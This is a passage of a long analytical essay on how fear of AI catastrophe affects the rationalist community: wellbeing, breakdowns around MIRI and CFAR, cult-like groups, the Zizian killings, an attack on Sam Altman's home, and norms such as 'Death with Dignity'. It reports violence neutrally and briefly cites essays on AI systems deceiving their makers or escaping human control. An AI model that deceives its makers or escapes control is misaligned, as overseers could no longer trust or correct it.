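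They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student society that reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, and decides to work on risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. The same community has given her the arguments, companionship and career advice, and she eventually notices how much it has shaped her life.

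The summary of a podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, makes the stronger claim that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", and traces much of this to American fears that China will build AGI first. The student's path isn't enough to establish that. A medical student also gets her textbooks, mentors, friends and jobs from one profession, but that doesn't make cancer less dangerous. To show a spiral, a researcher would need the same evidence as for Valentine's claim that members reinforce each other's alarm, or evidence that people who decide the danger is small lose their place in the community.

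A prize competition provides a little evidence on the second point. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. It awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each, one to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay criticising a well-known argument that AI systems will suddenly escape human control. Of the two second-prize essays, one put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, and the other did the same for the chance of AI systems deceiving their makers by default. The funder therefore did not pay only for alarming conclusions, but one-off prizes don't show whether sceptics can earn a salary in the field.

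People inside the field have made some of the same criticisms as Ahmed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it was too insular and its members did too little independent thinking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Insiders' criticism of their own field deserves some weight, although they risk less by making it in a community that admires people for admitting mistakes than they would elsewhere.

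### Comparisons with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about AI with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He concentrated on authors such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to move their minds into machines. He found that both literatures describe a flawed present, a coming transformation, and a better world whose inhabitants have new bodies. He also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute and argued that such promises raised the prestige of AI research and helped to attract money. Because most of the writers he studied expected something like salvation, his book is more useful for understanding the hopes that preceded LessWrong than the fears found there.

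The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology, and among groups focused on superintelligence. In "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism" (2019), she reported finding both hope and despair in how they talked about the end of the world. In another paper she examined Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made it famous. Singler compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they stand to lose so much if they don't and he exists. Her fieldwork describes hope and despair in these groups, but it cannot show how many members feel either.

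Some members think comparing the community to a religion overlooks what was unusual about it. In August 2025 Zack Davis, a longtime LessWrong writer, made this case to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was writing a book about the movement. Davis argued that Kurzweil's promises resemble religion much more than Yudkowsky's essays do, yet it was Yudkowsky who created a lasting subculture. He thought this was because people already fluent in science and technology found the essays credible. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, later gave Metz a less flattering explanation. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had come true and Yudkowsky had no comparable record, but that demand for apocalyptic warnings was growing faster than the credit people got for being right.

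Two careers are too few to decide between these explanations. Metz claimed he could recognise what someone would do from how close they were to the ideology, which would be easier to test. Davis later wished he had asked which traits Metz had in mind. Metz could write down predictions about a set of technology workers without knowing who belonged to the community, and others could then check them.

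### Wellbeing, savings and children

The only before-and-after measurement of wellbeing comes from CFAR, which surveyed about 135 people before they attended a workshop in 2014 or 2015 and again about a year later. On average, they reported slightly more satisfaction with their lives the second time. The survey had no comparison group, and people who regretted going may have been less likely to reply. It was also done years before "Death with Dignity". Still, if contact with the community usually made people miserable, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it.

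LessWrong's censuses and the surveys of AI-safety workers have covered members' beliefs much more than their sleep, savings or plans for children. Evidence on these parts of life therefore comes mostly from individual accounts, which are vivid but hard to generalise from. In 2024 a London effective altruist published scenes from his own life, beginning with a country walk in 2017 when a DeepMind researcher told him that AI able to do anything a human can do was coming soon. He didn't really believe it, but became frightened over the following years. The post's title comes from a remark that nobody in a certain organisation puts money into a pension.

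People have repeated that remark as a sign of how seriously others take short timelines, but it doesn't include the number of employees or their reasons. Young people on modest salaries often save little anyway. Where they worked also matters, because British employers must enrol most of their staff in a pension automatically. An office without pensions there would mean that each person had opted out, while in a country without such a rule it might only mean that nobody had signed up yet.

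In December 2025 a student who was turning 20 posted about growing up in what might be the last years before an AI catastrophe. A 21-year-old replied that he had gone through the same thing, burnt out and become depressed. He said he had recovered through meditation, coaching and a lot of experimenting with how his own mind worked, and now had more energy and better judgement than when he was in fight-or-flight. The student answered that the post had sounded much more depressed than intended. The student reported grieving more than most people but being happy most days, and worried that feeling too calm could lead to an unfounded belief that everything would be fine.

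Brady and colleagues found a similar mistake on Twitter, where people overestimated how outraged a writer had been. A researcher who rated members' distress from their posts could also overestimate it.

Another member admitted that part of them suspected the concern was a shared mental illness that the group kept reinforcing. But the calmer and more grounded this member felt, the healthier it seemed to acknowledge the risk. That counts slightly, at least for this person, against Valentine's idea that private pain makes the danger seem real.

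Distress may also come from members' moral views. One reader pointed out that many rationalists are utilitarians, who think they should do whatever produces the most good for everyone, which leaves them little room to put themselves first. Even a selfish person could reason similarly. The reader supposed that someone working on alignment has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the critical contribution, but might live for a million years if AI goes well. One ten-thousandth of a million years is 100 years, so an unhappy career could be worth it on paper. The reader doubted that most people work this out in detail. But if many members think this way, they could be miserable even at a fairly low p(doom), and lowering that estimate might not help them much.

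Some well-known members have continued to have children. Scott Alexander became the father of twins in 2023. Julia Wise, a prominent effective altruist, has written about raising her three children while expecting AI to transform the world they grow up in. Taking the danger seriously therefore does not rule out having a family, but these cases cannot show how many members have decided against it.

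Anna Salamon spent years helping to run CFAR's workshops, so she saw far more people than any of these writers did. In "Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles" (2020), she tried to explain why some people became disoriented after they took AI risk seriously. She distinguished puzzles that teach a person to see the world more clearly from puzzles that reward a person for obscuring it. A carpenter working out why a shelf keeps falling is solving the first kind, and a child learning which facts to leave out so that a parent won't get angry is solving the second.

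Salamon thought that CFAR had worked on both kinds of puzzle, helping people reason but also looking for ways to get them past the ordinary reluctance to act on strange arguments. That reluctance may protect a person's sleep, friendships and common sense, even when it looks irrational. An organisation that learns to remove it can lead people to act on bad arguments as well as good ones. Salamon had no comparison group either, and people who pay for a course in changing how they think may already be unsettled. But she was criticising her own organisation's methods, which makes her account more credible than a similar charge from a rival.

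### Breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2019 essay on timelines, published a much more personal one in October 2021. She had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and in October 2017 had a psychotic episode in which she believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. Another former insider had just described psychological harm at Leverage Research, a secretive organisation on the edge of the community. Taylor wrote that much of what had shocked readers about Leverage had also happened in and around MIRI and CFAR. She reported several other psychiatric hospitalisations in that circle and two suicides in the wider community.

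Taylor blamed the environment for part of this. People around her believed that the fate of the world might depend on a few researchers, and that careless words could bring dangerous AI closer. MIRI told its researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. This kind of secrecy makes it hard to check a frightening thought with other people. Taylor thought that this isolation and the belief that her own mistakes could be catastrophic had shaped her delusions.

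Taylor's essay drew hundreds of comments. Some former colleagues said that their experience had been very different, and that by modelling her essay on the Leverage account she had implied a similarity she had not shown. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, suggested another cause. He said Taylor had belonged to a circle, influenced by Vassar, whose members saw ordinary society as corrupt and tried to escape it through intense conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs.

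Vassar rejected this when the two men spoke. Alexander then updated his comment to say they agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community's social network, and that Vassar might not have been a central member of that group. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had spread through the group and done unintended harm, and Vassar still denied it.

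The breakdowns clustered in one circle, and that matters more than who was right about Vassar. Fear of AI was common throughout the community, so if fear alone had caused the breakdowns, they should have been spread more evenly. Something local probably contributed, such as drugs, sleeplessness, a particular set of ideas or friends who were already unwell. Fear may still have made these factors more dangerous, or at least supplied the content of the delusions. To separate the effects of fear from those of the circle, someone would need to compare MIRI staff who had no contact with the circle to members who had never worked on AI.

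Nobody has established how unusual the number of cases was. Suppose that 50 out of every 100,000 young adults have a first psychotic episode each year. Over three years, one would expect 0.45 cases in a community of 300 people and 4.5 in a community of 3,000. Four cases would therefore be about nine times the normal rate in the smaller community but unremarkable in the larger one. Either size is plausible, depending on whether one counts only the staff of a few organisations and their friends or everyone in the Bay Area who goes to rationalist events.

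### Why some small groups went wrong

Ozy Brennan, a writer and longtime member, wrote "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" (2025) for the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some did no obvious harm, while others ended in abuse, breakdowns or death. Brennan spoke to people who had been close to these groups and looked for what the groups had in common.

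Readers of the Sequences can come away believing that there is an art of better thinking, and that those who master it may join a small elite that shapes the future of humanity. This promise draws people in, but most find that the art helps a little. Someone who had hoped for a transformation may then turn to a leader who claims to have the missing piece. The community also teaches people to take unusual arguments seriously, so they lose the protection most people get from quickly dismissing such arguments as ridiculous.

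Belief in an approaching catastrophe raises the stakes of everything a group does. If members believe the future depends on whether a few people can repair their minds, an argument over the washing-up may seem to reveal a flaw that could doom the world, and spending six hours discussing it seems reasonable. Isolation makes this worse. A person who gets housing, work, friends and something like therapy from the same few people loses all of them by leaving, and has nobody outside the group to ask whether any of this is normal. Brennan thought groups with practical work were safer, since their plans could visibly fail.

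Brennan's explanation is plausible, and it gives AI a limited role. Fear of catastrophe can make an isolated group more intense, but many groups have become just as intense through religion, politics or psychotherapy. A common weakness of Brennan's method is that it starts from the groups that failed. Many rationalist households have similar members who read the same things and share the same beliefs about AI, but they attract no attention because nothing goes wrong in them. Nobody can say how dangerous isolation is without knowing how many of these households are just as isolated.

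### The Zizians

The most violent case involves a handful of people around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who writes as Ziz. Her blog combined LessWrong's ideas about decision-making with an absolute commitment to animals and contempt for compromise. In November 2019, police arrested her and three others outside a CFAR reunion, where they had protested in masks and robes. The group had therefore turned against the community's institutions three years before the first death. Outsiders call the group's members Zizians, but LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

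Investigators link six deaths to the Zizians. A member died in 2022 during an attack on a landlord in California. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead in their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 the landlord was killed, and three days later a border agent, David Maland, and a member, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in early 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail and none of their cases had gone to trial.

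| Defendant | Allegation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal case) | Pleaded not guilty; will represent herself (November 2026) |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty (September 2026) |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents | Denies it; prosecutors filed charges in June 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Lying when she bought a gun used in Vermont | Case pending (early 2026) |
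| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences in Maryland | Reportedly on hold for LaSota (since August 2026) and for Blank; pending for Zajko when last reported (June 2026) |
| Two members in California | Taking part in the 2022 attack on the landlord | Awaiting trial (January 2026) |
| Another member in California | Murdering the landlord | Case pending (January 2026) |

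The California entries come from The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. LaSota's decision to represent herself comes from Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. In *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, on the conservative website The Post Millennial, Andy Ngo says that LaSota's Maryland state case has been on hold since August and that Blank's is on hold too. Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, notes that prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings, although the authorities describe her as the leader.

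The prosecution's evidence against Zajko is circumstantial. The district attorney told reporters "We don't have a smoking gun", according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. He cited text messages, and shell casings from her garden in Vermont that matched those at her parents' house. He also said that enhanced audio from a video captured one of two people outside the house saying "Mom". Zajko suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

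Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont shooting. The authorities said that agents stopped the car for an immigration inspection because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, and that Youngblut got out and fired without warning. In a filing described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the lawyers say that the agents already knew the visa was valid and decided, more than half an hour after the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". The court has yet to try the case. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a hearing in late September was the first in more than a year.

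Even if prosecutors prove every charge, the cases would provide little evidence about fear of AI. They concern a landlord, a member's parents and a traffic stop, and none of the reported allegations involves an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe. The cases fit Brennan's account of a small, isolated group better than a general theory about doom. Other rationalists had published warnings about LaSota's circle before the Vermont shooting. Those warnings are strong evidence against the idea that the wider community approved of the group, though they don't show whether the community could have acted sooner.

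### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A 2026 case is much more directly connected to AI. Police say that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate on fire, and less than an hour later threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to court filings cited in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he wrote of "impending extinction", threatened AI executives, and said he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing.

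He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His public defender called the case "a property crime, at best", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*, and said he is autistic and was in an acute mental health crisis. Prosecutors called the attack targeted and planned. In July, the judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

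Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation but had joined its public chat server about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous".

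If the prosecutors are right, he accepted the argument about extinction and turned to violence because of it. The defence could also be right about his mental health, since illness can determine what a person does with a belief without having caused the belief. But the case offers little support for the idea that a close-knit group drove him to violence. He wrote 34 messages in two years, about one every three weeks, though he may have read far more than he wrote. The reported link is also to a campaign group, which overlaps with the rationalist community but is distinct from it.

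### A study that could separate the causes

All these accounts come from people who had a reason to write or who attracted a reporter. If 100 out of 1,000 members were seriously distressed, and each was five times as likely as a calm member to publish an essay about life under the threat of AI, about 36% of the essays would come from the distressed 10%. The accounts could also understate distress, because people who have left in despair, or who fear for their jobs, may write nothing.

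A better study would track newcomers to LessWrong or a local meetup alongside people of similar age and education who only follow AI news. Researchers would give both groups standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and ask about sleep, savings, friends outside the community, plans for children, timelines and p(doom). A second comparison group, perhaps climate campaigners, would help separate the effects of this community from the effects of worrying about any large danger. The researchers would repeat the questions every six months and try especially hard to reach people who had left.

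Suppose, for example, that 25% of newcomers and 15% of people who only follow the news show signs of depression at the start, and that two years later the figures are 30% and 18%. The original gap of 10 percentage points cannot be an effect of membership, because the newcomers had only just joined. Depression then rose by 5 points among members and 3 among the others, so life in the community could account for at most about 2 points. Someone who saw only the final gap of 12 points might attribute all of it to the community.

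Even this design could mislead if people join just as their lives are about to get worse. Organisers of workshops and fellowships with more qualified applicants than places could avoid this by choosing among them at random, then following both those admitted and those turned away. They would also learn whether their programmes help.

Psychosis is too rare to study in this way. At a rate of 50 cases per 100,000 people a year, even a study of 10,000 participants would see only about five first episodes each year. Researchers would do better to start with people who have had an episode, match each with several similar members who have not, and compare their drug use, sleep, family history, living arrangements and work on AI. Lethal violence is even rarer, so investigators have to work from individual histories, many of which will be incomplete until the trials end.

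## Which norms raise or lower members' sense of urgency?

LessWrong offers a lot of advice about living with the prospect of an AI catastrophe, and much of it conflicts. Some of the best-known essays tell readers to take personal responsibility for the outcome and keep the danger in mind. Others tell them to sleep, save money and have children. An essay shows only what one member recommends, and readers may not follow it. But a community that only wanted to keep its members frightened would have had no reason to write the calmer essays.

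Urgency and alarm can also change independently. Several of the writers who urge calm think the world has very little time. They want readers to feel less alarmed, partly so that those readers can do more.

### Acting on a strange argument

Rationalists tend to think people should act on a good argument even if its conclusion sounds bizarre and their friends laugh. Their slogan "shut up and multiply" means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and accepting the answer, however odd it feels.

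In *Something to Protect* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a person needs something like a daughter's life at stake to become "desperate enough to resort to math". He offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many readers prefer the certainty. He then asks them to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500. She has an 80% chance of living if they choose certainty (400 out of 500) and a 90% chance if they gamble. A summary on LessWrong's wiki turns this into a point about fear, that it takes "something really scary" for people to let calculation override their intuitions.

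On this view fear can improve reasoning, while Valentine thinks fear distorts it. The daughter example can't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky supplies the probabilities. With AI, people have to estimate the probabilities first. Someone whose fear has inflated an estimate from 2% to 20% can multiply correctly and still get an answer ten times too large.

Scott Alexander defends the opposite habit in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013). He thinks most people do well to ignore arguments they cannot refute, since a clever enough person can argue for anything. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history to fit his own theories, and thought he was obviously right. Then he thought the same of the critics, and then of the replies to the critics. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in that field and should trust the historians. Alexander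 takes the risk from AI seriously, so he doesn't apply this habit to every strange idea. It works best where experts broadly agree, which they don't about AI.

### Owning the problem

Another norm, *heroic responsibility*, comes from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. LessWrong's editors define it in the site's entry as the responsibility to get a job done no matter what, without passing any of it to others. In chapter 75, Hermione thinks she has done enough about a bullied girl once she has told a teacher. Harry disagrees, telling her that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault", and that having tried her best is no excuse.

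Under the norm of heroic responsibility, a person remains responsible for a problem until it is fixed. A nurse who notices a faulty machine would ordinarily report it to the engineers and go home. A nurse with heroic responsibility comes back in the morning to check that somebody has unplugged it. This is an improvement, because hazards often persist while everyone assumes that someone else has dealt with them. With AI, though, there is no simple fix to check and no point at which the job is done. If a thousand people each accept the whole blame for the fate of the world, each is burdened by an outcome that they can probably change only a little. One commenter realised that an anxiety disorder had shaped much of their attitude to heroic responsibility.

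The norm also gives no guidance about which jobs to take on. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that Osama bin Laden took on leading a global jihad when he could have left it to somebody else, and that campaigners for new housing and the neighbours who will do anything to block it are both showing heroic responsibility. Similarly, a founder who starts an AI company because they trust nobody else to build AI safely, and a protester who tries to close that company, may each believe that the job has fallen to them.

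Another reader suggested that heroic responsibility itself requires you to stay quiet and watch other people make mistakes if stopping the work around you would probably do more harm than good. The amendment is sensible, but it removes much of the drama that makes the original passage memorable. The speaker in that passage is a fictional eleven-year-old, and Yudkowsky has said that he promises to endorse only what the novel says about science and rationality.

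Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, asked for almost the reverse in *Call to Vigilance* (2021). The essay closed a series in which he argued that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Such a series normally ends with a call to action, but he thought people knew too little about which actions would help, so he asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He asked them to take the few steps that seemed clearly good, and otherwise to learn about AI, meet others with the same concern and move their careers closer to the problem. He wrote that an entrepreneur with a billion-dollar idea might shout "let's go for it", but that he himself felt slightly sick and wanted to sit down and think.

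Karnofsky's advice lowers the pressure to act today without lowering the stakes. Its weakness is that he doesn't say how a reader would know when to stop preparing. If AGI arrives in 2033, the median date among the leaders at the 2026 summit, someone who began retraining when the essay appeared had about twelve years, and five have already passed.

### Whether to keep looking

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), a member who had become a parent the year before compares the feeling of facing AI catastrophe to having a terminally ill relative, except that everybody else, including the baby, has the illness too. The writer guesses that the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%, and advises readers not to look away. The writer argues that a person who believes in the danger but never thinks about it might as well not believe in it, and therefore rules out false hope and deliberate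 distraction. To change a painful feeling, the writer says, people should correct a mistaken belief or change the situation that causes it.

The writer calls someone who lives this way a "Looker" and expects to spend more than the ideal amount of time looking at the danger, though this might be good for the planet, the writer thinks, because nearly everyone else looks far too little. But one person's extra hour of dread doesn't reduce other people's neglect unless it leads to a better plan or a useful conversation, and after a while more looking leads to neither.

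The guide recommends sleep, play, hobbies and time with family rather than an emergency mode in which people suspend ordinary life. It borrows from forms of therapy in which people learn to make room for a painful feeling instead of fighting it. The writer says that a good meal or an exhilarating drive is still worth having with a sense of doom in the background, and that the feeling fades sooner if one leaves it alone.

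The writer also admits being tempted to raise their own p(doom), because uncertainty is hard to bear and a person who has already given up hope has less to lose when bad news comes. Depression pushes predictions in the same direction. The writer tries to resist these pressures, but if other members feel them too and resist less, their estimates will be too high for reasons other than status or thrill.

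In a 2015 essay, Nate Soares, later MIRI's president, had given nearly the opposite advice about mood. He described a "grim-o-meter", an internal dial with perhaps seven to twelve settings, which many people try to match to the state of the world. Soares thought this was hopeless, because so few settings cannot represent billions of lives and an honest reading would keep the dial at its maximum. He advised people to set it by the work in front of them instead, turning it up when a task is hard and down when they have a chance to rest. He thought someone could feel cold resolve about the world's problems and then enjoy a picnic.

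Soares and the Looker disagree mainly about whether a person's feelings should match the facts, because Soares was not asking anyone to think less about them. His own career shows how much mood and urgency can differ, since he later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), also rejects drama without changing his estimate of the risk. When journalists ask how he is coping with the end of the world, he tells them, "By having a great distaste for drama, and remembering that it's not about me." He doubted a longer answer would help anyone, but Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer who had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about AI, persuaded him to write one.

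As a novelist, Yudkowsky regards going mad at the approach of doom as a cliché, and he declines to write himself that way. He also refuses to make his feelings the subject, and sides with President Truman, who was furious when the physicist Robert Oppenheimer came to him with his remorse about the atomic bomb. Finally, he decides to stay sane. He doesn't rehearse the idea that he will break down, because he thinks people who keep telling themselves that a collapse would be natural are more likely to have one. He insists that this is a choice about what to do and involves no pretence about the odds. He calls sanity a "skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn it, but makes an exception for illnesses that need medicine.

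Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, thought this missed the difficulty. People might want to behave sanely but not know how, especially if their sense of purpose had depended on leaving something behind. Someone replied that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and that he could replace it whenever he thought of a better one. Another reader objected that sanity requires more than avoiding melodrama, and that Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists might cost him chances to be heard.

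His advice is also hard to combine with heroic responsibility, because a person who follows both must accept the entire task without making the story about their own success or failure. Telling people that everything is always their fault seems a poor way to teach them to do both.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that people struggle to stay motivated by plans that raise the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". He suggested they aim instead to help humanity fail with slightly more dignity, for example by making sure somebody had at least warned the company that built the fatal system.

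He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds is worth one bit of dignity. Going from a 1% chance of survival to 2% moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, and going from 50% to 67% moves them from 1:1 to 2:1. Both changes gain about one bit, though the second adds about seventeen times as much to the chance of survival. People who expect to fail can therefore still see themselves making progress. The scale doesn't change which of two known improvements is better, because a higher chance of survival always means higher odds.

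Most of the practical advice was restrained. He told readers not to act as if a clever scheme would work just because everyone would die otherwise. Someone who assumes three separate lucky breaks, each with a 20% chance, is planning for a world with a probability below 1%. He advised people to have their breakdowns in private, to tell the truth even when it frightens others, and to keep their ethical rules, since the extreme acts that tempt desperate people wouldn't save the world anyway. He said he had burned himself out to some degree when he thought the chances were nearer 50% and extra effort was worth most, and was now trying a little less hard.

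Readers drew opposite conclusions from the post. One replied with an obscenity and said that, emotionally, the slogan amounted to giving up. Another wrote that the post had brought them to tears. A third thought that no longer pretending success was certain felt like standing on solid ground, a more joyful and creative place to be. A fourth was considering leaving a well-paid job to look for ways to prevent the catastrophe, because they found the thought of everyone dying soon more motivating than donating money.

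Publishing the post on April Fool's Day made things worse. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling readers to work out for themselves what is true. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved, a MIRI colleague later explained that only the title and that answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to share the view. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded had put the risk of catastrophe at 66% to 98%.

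A member known as landfish proposed another slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly works out which cards, or "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if one will come. Landfish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but with a healthier mindset. For most people, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Landfish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who said that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation.

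Critics answered that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, while someone working on AI who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One critic added that a plan for doing great damage is much easier to find than a plan for solving alignment, so a slogan could inspire many good projects and still do harm if it convinced a few people that drastic action was necessary. Landfish took the concern seriously but thought that people inclined to rash plans are usually bad at carrying them out.

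The two slogans recommend nearly the same actions, so the choice between them depends on how people respond to poor odds. MIRI's commenter suggested that members try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them. That makes sense for an individual, but Yudkowsky was addressing thousands of readers. Readers who treated his post as a forecast had reason to despair, though its advice about honesty and effort gave those who read on a reason to continue.

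### What kind of emergency is it?

Several people had told Anna Salamon that they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Salamon accepts that the word has some justification and proposes two principles for how to respond.

The first concerns time. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up debts or calling in favours. She calls this borrowing from the future. Someone who wants to achieve as much as possible in the next five hours may be right to stay up all night, but over a year they would probably achieve more by going to bed.

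The second principle is about knowing what to do. If people will certainly lose their home unless they pay the mortgage, it may make sense for them to work long hours in a mind-numbing job. They give up some of their general abilities for money, which they know will solve the problem. When nobody understands the problem accurately, those abilities are worth more because any of them might turn out to matter. Together the principles give four cases.

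| | You know what to do | You don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours or weeks** | Suspend much of ordinary life and do it | Mostly protect your health and general abilities, and find out more |
| **Years** | Work steadily at a pace you can keep up | Live close to normally and build abilities that could help in many situations |

Salamon mostly puts AI in the bottom right-hand corner. She would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years, or in more than thirty. She relies less on the dates than on her belief that people understand poorly how to make AI safe. For all she knows, someone who is burning out on one project might contribute at least as much within five years by building general skills. Shorter timelines alone would therefore not refute her. A critic would have to show that people now know what to do, as a safety tester with three weeks to check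 a model before its release might.

She also describes a different response to an emergency. A friend who had cancer told her that the illness had put them in touch with what mattered in life. Taking AI risk seriously might similarly wake people up and help them drop stale habits, face small conflicts, try riskier research and see their friends now instead of in a future that may not come. An observer can distinguish the two responses by how people live. People who have woken up tend to be unusually good at looking after their home, health and curiosity, while those who are borrowing from the future live on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in and say they have no time to read a textbook.

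Salamon thinks the community should prepare by cultivating trust, integrity, scientific and engineering skill, friendship, and experience of finishing projects, including ones that have nothing to do with AI. She still wants people to do the obvious alignment experiments if they can do so without exhausting themselves. She also hopes they won't set aside romance or children for the sake of AI, though she admits that this is her hardest opinion to justify. She suspects that people who set aside their deepest personal goals lose some of their ability to care about anything.

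A reader who later reviewed Salamon's essay said it had shown them why they found emergencies attractive. In a fire, every move is forced and nobody has to feel awkward or weigh difficult choices. The reviewer also called emergencies "memetically fit", meaning the idea spreads well, because anyone who convinces others that their issue is an emergency can draw a lot of attention and effort from them at once. The reviewer now believes there are far fewer real emergencies than people claim. This is close to the claim that concern about AI catastrophe is a social game, but real emergencies also draw attention, so drawing attention doesn't show that an emergency is false. A June 2026 post by a member, "A simple argument for trying less hard", still linked to the essay.

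### "You will be OK"

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, became concerned for the community's young people after seeing the December 2025 post by the student who was turning 20. His *You will be OK* argues that if there is some chance of doom that you can't influence, you should focus on the futures in which it doesn't happen. Americans and Russians grew up under a real threat of nuclear war and still went about their lives. Barak says people should take the obvious precautions against risks they have some control over, such as car accidents, and then stop thinking about those risks. He says this applies even to someone like him, whose job is partly to reduce the risk from AI.

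Readers quickly objected to the title, and on 1 January 2026 Barak added an explanation. He predicted that AI would most likely improve nearly everybody's life enormously, and he recommended that people live from day to day on the working hypothesis that things will be all right. He said he was not promising this to every reader and did not want governments or companies, including his own, to become complacent.

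One reader accepted the hypothesis but rejected the prediction as a reason for it, because an outcome can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, but the risk is still a good reason not to smoke. Barak answered that his advice about precautions covered such cases. Another reader worried that AI companies select for extreme optimism. Someone replied that this makes it more striking that many of their staff, including Barak, think AI could go very badly.

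The most forceful criticism came from a MIRI employee, who said that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself, not overreacting to a small risk of disaster. In an ordinary bad economy, people can form realistic expectations and plan around them, the employee argued, but forecasts now range from little automation to almost total automation, equally credible experts contradict each other, and few young people have enough money to prepare for every possibility. The employee also resented being reassured by someone who was earning millions from what might be humanity's biggest mistake. Barak conceded that he had addressed only some of people's fears, and perhaps not the most important ones. By the end of a long exchange, the employee felt that they understood each other.

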